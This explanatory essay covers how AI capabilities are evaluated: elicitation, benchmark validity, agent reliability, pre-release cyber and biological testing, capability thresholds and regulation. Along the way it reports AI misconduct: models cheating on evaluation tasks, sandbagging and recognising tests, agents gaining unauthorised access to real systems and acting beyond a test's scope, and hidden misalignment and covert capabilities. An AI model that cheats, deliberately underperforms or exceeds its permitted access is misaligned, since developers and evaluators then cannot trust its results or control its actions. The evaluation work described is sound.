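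A single fair success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. A failure may have happened because the instructions were unclear, a tool was missing, the budget ran out, a safeguard blocked the answer, or the model did not make a full effort. An evaluator has to rule out all of these before concluding that the model *cannot* do the task.

A success doesn't show that a model has a capability if it came from a lucky guess or a copied answer. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other publicly available model METR had tested on them. Someone has to read the record of a successful attempt by such a model before counting it.

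### How evaluators elicit a capability

Elicitation is the practical answer to all those alternative explanations. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science amounts to roughly this procedure:

1. Decide what level of performance to measure. It may be the most that anyone could get out of the model, or what an ordinary customer would get.
2. Divide the items into three sets with no overlap: two to five for exploring, about 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test.
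3. Run the exploratory items and compare the results with published scores. A large gap may mean that the company hosting the model has compressed it or set it up wrongly.
4. Read the transcripts of failed attempts and sort them by cause, such as a misread instruction, a badly formatted answer or a refusal.
5. Change the settings that might remove each cause. The evaluator can reword the prompt, add a tool or raise the *reasoning effort*, which controls how much working the model writes before it answers. Rerun the tuning items after each change, and record the change and its effect.
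6. When the gains stop, run the best configuration on the final items.

Splitting the items makes scores less precise. A benchmark of 200 items leaves about 50 for the final test, and a score of 50% on those has a margin of error of 14 points either way. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of items in each set matters more.

The procedure does not establish that the evaluator has reached the model's limit. The gains may stop because the model can do no better or because the evaluator has run out of ideas.

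### How far the conditions move a score

Changes to a test that look minor can shift the score a lot. Listing the answer options in the prompt raised Mixtral's score on science questions by about 25 points. For agents, the equivalent of the prompt is the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the same freelance projects through two scaffolds. It completed 1.7% of them from a command line and 0.8% when it had to operate a graphical desktop. Those percentages represent about four projects and two, so the difference could easily be chance.

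Safeguards have a clearer effect on scores. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and later re-released it with a classifier that looks for cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on APEX-SWE, a set of software tasks, where the score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. The drop was 2 points on tasks that required connecting systems and 19 points on tasks that required finding faults from a running system's records. The score on a separate set of professional-services tasks barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

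Mercor says the re-release seems to struggle with diagnosis. The classifier is a simpler explanation, because it flags harmless debugging requests, which the older model then handles. If so, users had lost access to an ability the re-release still had.

Evaluators disagreed about whether Fable 5's score should include refusals and answers from its substitute, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls an evaluation that includes them "practical" and one of Fable 5 alone "pure". Artificial Analysis recorded the substitute answering roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. If all tasks counted equally, the choice could change the result by at most 8 points, and probably much less, since Opus 4.8 would solve some of those tasks. Customers need the practical score, while anyone judging how dangerous the model would be if an attacker got past the safeguards needs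 the pure one.

The effect of computing budget is harder to isolate, because evaluators tend to raise the budget along with other improvements. But the Network cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute on cyber tasks, where larger budgets produced higher success rates. A model's failure at a low budget is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform for an attacker with a larger one.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

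These causes of failure are all accidents of the set-up, but a model could also score low on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. In staged experiments, some models have done worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the skill. These experiments show that a model can hold back when it has a reason to, but not how often this happens in ordinary tests.

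To hold back only on tests, a model needs some way to tell them from real use. Models sometimes write, in their reasoning before an answer, that a task looks like an evaluation. The Network asks evaluators to report these comments, and warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Nobody yet has a good way to measure recognition that a model doesn't write down.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, this does little to weaken the claim that it *can* do something. A model that works harder because the questions look like an exam has still solved them. Recognition is a bigger problem for the claim that a model can't do something, because a model that recognises tests and has a reason to fail them would do better outside the test than in it. The margin of error would not reflect this. Adding questions makes a score more precise, but it can't correct an error that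 pushes every answer in the same direction.

Further training on the task can partly check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. Suppose a model scores 10% on a set of chemistry problems. The evaluator trains it briefly on 50 worked solutions and tests it on new problems. If the score jumps to 70%, the model can hardly have learned so much chemistry from 50 examples, so it probably had most of the ability already. If the score rises only to 12%, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the ability. Researchers have tried this on models they had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, and training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability.

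The check needs correct solutions to train on, which may not exist for the hardest tasks. Training by reward is less dependable because it strengthens correct answers that the model already produces, and a model that always holds back produces none. An outside evaluator also needs the developer's permission to train the model. Longer training may teach the model the skill instead of revealing that it already had it. This distinction matters less for a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker could train it the same way.

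### From an exam to a job

Even if a model makes a full effort, we still need to know what its score measures. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses the term *construct* for the hidden property a test is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or coding ability. It adopts the psychologist Denny Borsboom's strict definition. A test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, so correlation isn't enough. If the models that score highest on a coding test are those trained on the website its items came from, the scores may be stable and still measure memory.

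For a test T and a capability C, the inference from a high score then looks like this:

1. The model scored high on T.
2. T covers the main parts of C.
3. The model's ability at C caused the high score.
4. The ability carries over from the conditions of the test to the conditions of use.

Therefore the model is able at C.

For example, T could be a set of medical exam questions and C could be clinical work. A typical question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results in a paragraph and offers four diagnoses. In a clinic, someone has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, and the patient may forget to mention an important symptom. The exam leaves all of that out, so the second step fails. The third may also fail if textbooks in the training data contain the questions. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the fourth with a hypothetical score of 95% on textbook questions,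 since real cases are noisier and more ambiguous.

People have some reason to trust medical exams. A student who passes has usually also spent years on hospital wards, so students who pass tend to have skills that the exam doesn't test. A language model can acquire the knowledge without that experience. The link between exam results and practice depends on how medical schools train people, so evaluators have to establish it separately for models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites a position paper in which Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues ask builders of medical benchmarks to put construct validity first.

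The 95% can still support a narrower claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the interpretation rather than of the test, so the same score can support one claim but not another. They recommend stating the intended inference, listing the conditions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each condition, and narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. Here the narrowed claim might be that the model answers textbook questions well, which is useful to a medical student but insufficient for a hospital.

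### Benchmarks of general ability

A doctor could describe "clinical work" in detail. In 2021, Raji, Denton and colleagues objected to benchmarks for targets that lack such a description, like general language understanding. Freiesleben and Zezulka restate the objection by distinguishing a task as an idea, such as translation, from the concrete form a benchmark gives it, such as English texts paired with German ones. Experts can argue about whether those texts are a fair selection of what translators do, but they can't do the same for general language understanding, because there is no agreed list of its parts to select from. On this view, SuperGLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, could never measure what people took it to measure.

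Narrower benchmarks have problems as well. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how benchmark builders connect their tasks to the ability they say they measure. It warns that weak links lead to unsupported scientific claims, misdirected research and poorly grounded policy, and it offers builders a checklist. Much like the checklist, the Network now asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, list what they leave out, justify each choice of task, and report separate scores for separate components.

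Defenders of general benchmarks can reasonably argue that the tests measure something in particular, because their results mostly agree with each other. The Epoch Capabilities Index describes each model with one number, and that number predicts fairly well how the model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken.

The agreement is real, but it doesn't reveal its own cause. Let $a$ and $b$ be two abilities, say mathematics and programming, scaled to have a variance of 1 across models, and let their correlation be $r$. Perhaps they are simply two related abilities. Or perhaps a general ability $g$ contributes to both, along with independent special abilities $u$ and $v$:

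$$a = \sqrt{r}\,g + \sqrt{1-r}\,u, \qquad b = \sqrt{r}\,g + \sqrt{1-r}\,v$$

If $g$, $u$ and $v$ each have a variance of 1, then so do $a$ and $b$, and their correlation is exactly $r$, as before. Stanford AIMS Lab uses this to show that correlations among scores can't establish whether a general ability exists. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models may be better at everything because their developers spent more on everything.

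This hardly matters for prediction unless developers stop improving everything together. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reported a general index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, on the scale used at the time. On the software index, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, so someone choosing a programming assistant by the general index would have picked the weaker one.

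Benchmarks can also give similar results because they share a fault. Most consist of short, self-contained tasks that a program can mark, so a model might do well on all of them and badly on work that is long and hard to mark. Testing the model on actual work can rule this out, but more benchmarks of the same kind can't.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from jobs that people had already done for money. They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork to supply samples of their past work, and added a few dozen projects from other sources. After checking and cleaning the projects, they kept 240, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median cost was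 $200. The means were much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633.

The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy every criterion and still look unprofessional. They keep 230 of the projects private.

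In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5%. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 18% of the deliverables included corrupted or unusable files. In the same period, the best published scores on SWE-bench Verified were between 75% and 81%. It would have been badly wrong to infer from those scores that AI could take over remote work in general.

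Thirteen months later, the opposite inference had also failed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports an automation rate of 41.3% for the new model (99 of 240 projects), with a margin of error of about 6 points. The same page also has scores for the model and its predecessor on more conventional tests. The table's last column shows how much the odds (successes per failure) grew, because a ten-point gain is harder to achieve near the top of the scale.

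| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 1.5 |

The conventional scores showed the direction of the change correctly but gave little idea of its size. One possible reason is that a client rejects a project if any important part is wrong. If a project had 20 independent parts, an agent that improved from getting each part right 91.7% of the time to 95.7% would more than double the share of projects it completed, from 18% to 41%.

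Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from mid-2026, found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon therefore fits this benchmark poorly, because it relies on longer tasks being harder.

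The rise from 2.5% also reflects both better models and better elicitation. By the time of the update, when Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results, but published no figures that separate its effect from the model's. How much the 2025 agents would have managed under these conditions is unknown, so the 2.5% is weaker evidence of what they couldn't do than of what they did.

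People still judge the projects. The same update describes an automated judge calibrated to match human verdicts on earlier models. It ranked two newer models correctly, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice the difference.

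The human judges in the original study agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their verdicts were reliable. When almost every project fails, high agreement is likely even by chance: two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of them. An agreement figure from 2026, with many more borderline cases, would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every AI deliverable that had passed, which is better evidence that the few successes were genuine.

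Even a perfect automation rate would leave some work untested, because the index excludes jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. This may partly explain why Hong found that none of six leading models met the standard of an employee on Epoch AI's own tasks.

### What a human baseline compares

The automation rate is easy to interpret because it already includes a comparison with a person's work. Most scores need a separate *human baseline*, the result that people get on the same test. Without one, nobody can tell whether a score of 10% is poor or impressive. To make a baseline, the evaluator gives a group of people the same items under the same conditions as the model, pays them enough to try, and marks their answers with the same grader.

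A comparison with humans depends on who takes the test and under what conditions. GPQA's experts scored almost twice as high as its skilled outsiders, so a model could be "better than humans" when compared with one group but not the other. Experts are expensive, which keeps the groups small. If five specialists take a test and their scores typically differ by about 10 points, their average has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, however many questions they answer. People also tire, and they may lack tools they would use at work. If they make little effort, the model looks stronger by comparison, just as poor elicitation makes a model look weaker.

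The RLI avoids some of these problems because its professionals did the work for real clients, but it introduces others. Each AI deliverable is compared with one finished piece that its maker chose to offer as a sample, presumably a decent one. The comparison doesn't measure how often a second freelancer, with the same brief and no chance to ask the client questions, would have matched that sample. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human fixes that their projects had already adopted, so that rate could be well below 100%. An agent that scores 41% may therefore be closer to an ordinary freelancer than it appears.

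### Reliability behind an average

A human professional who finished two-fifths of their jobs would probably finish the same kinds each time, so clients would learn which jobs to send. Agents are less consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton study behind the comment to NIST, reports the results of running 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service.

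They measured whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently with

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ the share of runs in which the agent solved task $t$. A task that it solves every time, or never, counts 1. A task that it solves in four runs out of five counts 0.36, and three out of five counts 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 80% of the tasks therefore scores 1, while one that solves every task in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The measure rewards steady failure as much as steady success, so it is useful only next to accuracy. Five runs also flatter an erratic agent a little, since one that succeeded by coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0.

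Consistency was low for all models, and over 24 months of releases overall reliability improved far less than accuracy did. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more from run to run. Most agents coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. An evaluator who uses only one carefully tuned prompt can easily miss this sensitivity to wording.

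The study's setup limits how far its findings apply. It used one scaffold per benchmark, and only 26 τ-bench tasks, because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are behind today's best. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better at judging their own chances of success, because a confident agent looks overconfident when a faulty answer key marks its correct answer wrong.

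An unreliable agent's usefulness depends on whether it can judge its own chances of success. Newer models had become better *calibrated*, meaning that their reported confidence more closely matched how often they succeeded. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence gives no indication of which tasks it will fail. Newer models had generally become better at separating likely successes from likely failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest had got worse.

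An agent that gets 90% of an airline's refunds right can be useful if an employee checks each refund before it goes out. If the agent sends the refunds itself, one in ten is wrong, and if it is equally confident in all of them, the airline doesn't know which ones to check.

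## Why models are tested this way before release

Developers and governments use graded tests, among other methods, to try to find out before a model is released whether it could help someone attack a hospital's network or make a weapon. An airline can stop an AI agent from handling refunds if it gets too many wrong, but these harms would be much harder to undo.

### Why testing comes before release

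Misuse can begin the day a model becomes public. A skilled human attacker can work on only a few targets at a time, but anyone with enough money can run a thousand copies of a model at once. Defenders may need weeks to find and repair the weaknesses those copies exploit.

Finding a danger after release is late even when the weights stay on the developer's own servers, though the developer can still block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this and the finding may be useless, because anyone can keep a copy and train it to stop refusing requests. Limiting who receives the weights may not help. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly.

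### Graded tests and the alternatives

Graded tests are quick enough to run in the short time before a launch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI launched the model within days. A trial with human users would hardly have fitted into that time, since researchers have to recruit people, give them time to work and have experts mark the results. But only such a trial can measure how much more a person can do with the model's help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave concerning results from such trials as one reason for the company's strict biological safeguards, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

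Evaluators can also repeat a graded test and give the same one to several models. This is difficult with expert probing, in which a specialist questions a model freely and follows up anything odd, because two specialists will ask different questions. But a specialist may notice problems that no one thought to test for. When METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, its staff saw the model choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information, which a pass or fail mark would not have shown.

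Graded tests also let evaluators measure dangerous abilities without causing the harm itself. A model can attack a simulated network without harming a real company, and it can look for the fault in a laboratory procedure without anyone growing a pathogen. In 2026 these tests proved less safe than evaluators had assumed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.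 Evaluators had deliberately enabled internet access for that test, which AISI no longer does as standard in its cyber tests.

A recorded score is also harder for a developer to dismiss than a specialist's unfavourable impression, which it could call one person's opinion. If the developer announces before testing that five successes will trigger extra safeguards, it can't easily explain away six. This advantage disappears if the developer chooses the threshold after seeing the results.

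A developer can also gather evidence by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. By monitoring use, a developer can learn what people try to do with a model, which no benchmark can predict. Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. But a stage of a few days leaves little time to learn, and monitoring starts only after some users have the model.

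### Ruling a danger out

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model cannot break into well-defended company networks. It tests the model on a small, weakly defended network, and the model fails. Let $H$ stand for "the model can do the harm" and $T$ for "the model can pass the test". The argument is

1. $H \rightarrow T$: a model that could do the harm could also pass the test, because the test is easier.
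2. $\neg T$: the model can't pass the test, even under strong elicitation.

Therefore $\neg H$, the model can't do the harm.

The logic is valid, so any weakness must be in the premises. The first premise is false if a model can do the harm without the tested skill. A model that can't find flaws in software might still get into a company's systems by persuading an employee to reveal a password. The argument also covers only a model that works alone. If an attack has ten steps and the model fails at one, it may still greatly help a person who can do that step.

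Failed attempts establish the second premise only if the evaluator tried as hard as a determined attacker would, and tried enough times to rule out a low but dangerous success rate.

How convincing a failure has to be depends on the stakes. In an invented example, the developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is dangerous. Harmless models always fail the test, while dangerous ones pass 90% of the time and otherwise fail because of a missing tool or bad luck. After a failure,

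$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 2.4\%$$

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage, and safeguards costing $50 million would prevent it. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.5% ($50 million divided by $10 billion). The model's failure on the test doesn't bring the chance that low. For a failure to do so, the test would have to catch about 98% of dangerous models. If the damage were $1 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and the same failure would be enough to justify going without the safeguards.

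### When models pass the easy tests

If the model passes the test, the developer can no longer argue that the model is harmless because it fails. The model may still be harmless, since passing an easy test is weak evidence that it could carry out a difficult attack.

In June 2026, METR tried to put a quick upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. The tasks therefore gave no upper limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research reliably on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the general trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

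When models reach the top score on a test, developers can write a harder one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also used a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and the model scored 39.0% on it. The model may have seen the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the rebuilt version can again distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one.

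A harder test also weakens the first premise, that any model capable of the harm would pass. That premise was plausible because the test was much easier than the harm. As the test approaches the difficulty of a real attack, a dangerous model becomes more likely to fail for some incidental reason, so a failure is weaker evidence that the model is safe. A test as hard as the harm is better suited to showing that a danger exists.

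### Ruling a danger in

The argument for that purpose has different premises.

1. The model passes a test that is close to the harm.
2. The remaining differences between the test and reality would probably not stop an attacker.
3. People who might do the harm could get the model to use this ability for them.

Therefore the model needs safeguards.

The first premise is fairly easy to check by reading the record of a successful run to make sure the model didn't cheat. The second requires judgement about everything the test left out. A developer can change only the third, by training the model to refuse, restricting who may use it and monitoring what they do with it.

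This argument holds without proof that the model would succeed against a real target. In the example with $10 billion of damage, a 0.5% chance was enough to justify the safeguards. But needless safeguards can make a model less useful, as users of Claude Fable 5 found when its classifier diverted harmless debugging requests to a weaker model.

### Thresholds and safety margins

A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. The 2025 version requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

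OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. Neither criterion specifies a number of systems or a success rate, so someone has to judge whether test results meet it.

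Since tests are infrequent and may understate a model's ability, developers can set an alarm below the dangerous level. Let $d$ be the level at which the danger begins, $g$ the most that ability could grow before the next test, and $e$ the most by which the test could understate it. The alarm level $a$ should then satisfy

$$a \le d - g - e$$

If danger began at 180 on some scale, ability rose by 14 points a year, tests took place every six months and a score could be 3 points too low, the alarm would have to be set at 170 or below, to allow for 7 points of growth between tests and 3 points of error. In practice, the level at which danger begins is the hardest of these numbers to find, because nobody has seen the harm happen.

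Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, measured its safety margin in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to set the warning threshold a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. A model just below the threshold at one test would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, still below the dangerous level. This works only if dangerous abilities rise smoothly with effective compute.

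A developer can also act on uncertainty. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong for it to rule out the Critical level. Under this approach, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so a weak or ambiguous test no longer works in the developer's favour.

A model can cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to rewrite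 a vague threshold, but changing it as models approach it gives outsiders less assurance.

### From test to rating: GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's hardest test of hacking ability is a *cyber range*, a whole simulated network that a model has to work through alone. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small and weakly defended company. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that security experts reviewed the design and that the builders planted no route for an attacker to find.

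AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December. The times and costs come from Constantin.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help or internet access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further conditions. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI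 had intended. They had no login details but in effect began as an attacker with a foothold inside the network.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% on this network. Because every run used the same network, the test provides a sample of only one for judging how the models would perform on others. The result therefore proves that the models can compromise one hardened network from a foothold, but it does not show what share of real companies they could compromise.

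Because of the setup error, the test can't support the claim that the models could break in from outside. AISI plans to use two starting points in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, to measure the two abilities separately. The lack of defenders in the test is a larger gap, because security staff might catch a model that could reach every part of an undefended network. The AI security company Irregular did test whether models could evade detection. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at 52% of these challenges, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was apparently no better at evading detection. However, the success rate in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

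Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but the model then solved AISI's hardened network in every run that finished. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and the extra access at the start may explain some of the difference. Still, a developer that had used Irregular's result to rule out the danger would have had to withdraw that argument a few months later.

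OpenAI did not make that argument. In its system card of 17 November, the safety document that accompanies a model, it rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity. AISI thinks its results support this rating for the two Astra models, particularly the part of the definition about carrying out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and reserved a more permissive version for approved security specialists. It is unclear from the published accounts how far AISI's four days of testing influenced those decisions, and AISI's results became public only two weeks after the launch.

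A capability test can't show whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests disguised to get past its training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors use and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, which may stop an attacker before the tenth attempt.

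### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's August risk report has to show, more broadly, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic divides the case into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that hidden and severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. If every claim were well supported, the case could still hold without one of them.

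Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

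On this reading, the safety case depends mostly on the argument for ruling out a danger, which weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic says that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that they might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. METR had already failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5, one of the models in the report. Even if the conclusion was right for July 2026, it may be a poor basis for expecting the same a year later.

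### What frameworks and laws require

Most of the legal duties concern what a developer must assess and disclose. None of the laws below prohibits releasing a model because it scores above a set level.

The European Union sets the most demanding standards for test quality. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. The Code calls for evaluations with *internal validity*, meaning that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, and *external validity*, meaning that the result carries over to conditions outside the test. It also calls for evaluations to be reproducible, so that others can repeat them and get the same result. For Zero Energy, the setup error is a problem of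 internal validity, and the absence of security staff is a problem of external validity.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

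Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks give them a reason to promise less. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused Anthropic of doing this by dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and by writing a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A developer may reasonably want flexibility when a two-year-old test no longer measures anything, but it can replace the test without giving up the commitment that depended on it.

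### Improvement after the test

A test before release can understate what a model will be able to do a year later, because people may find better tools, prompts and software for it even if its weights stay the same. AISI presents its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for similar reasons. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on Zero Energy, might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

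Developers also keep training their models. AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. The newer version also solved an industrial control range three times in ten. No earlier model had solved it.

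The safety margin is meant to cover such gains. The EU's Code of Practice requires margins that allow for improvements after the assessment and for weak elicitation during it. For a hosted model, the margin has to last only until the next test, because the developer can add safeguards if the results get worse. For downloadable weights, there may be no useful next test, so $g$ in the formula has to include every improvement anyone will ever make to the model, which no evaluator can estimate with much confidence.

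### Use inside the company

Developers' own staff often use a model before the public does. Anthropic's risk report covered an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. If a test of such a model finishes the day before release, it is too late to guard against anything the model has already done inside the company.

The damage can even happen during testing, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

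Testing models before internal use is part of the answer. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it, and monitors everything its agents write and do. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment. Outside evaluators have begun to examine internal use too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they run internally. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state.

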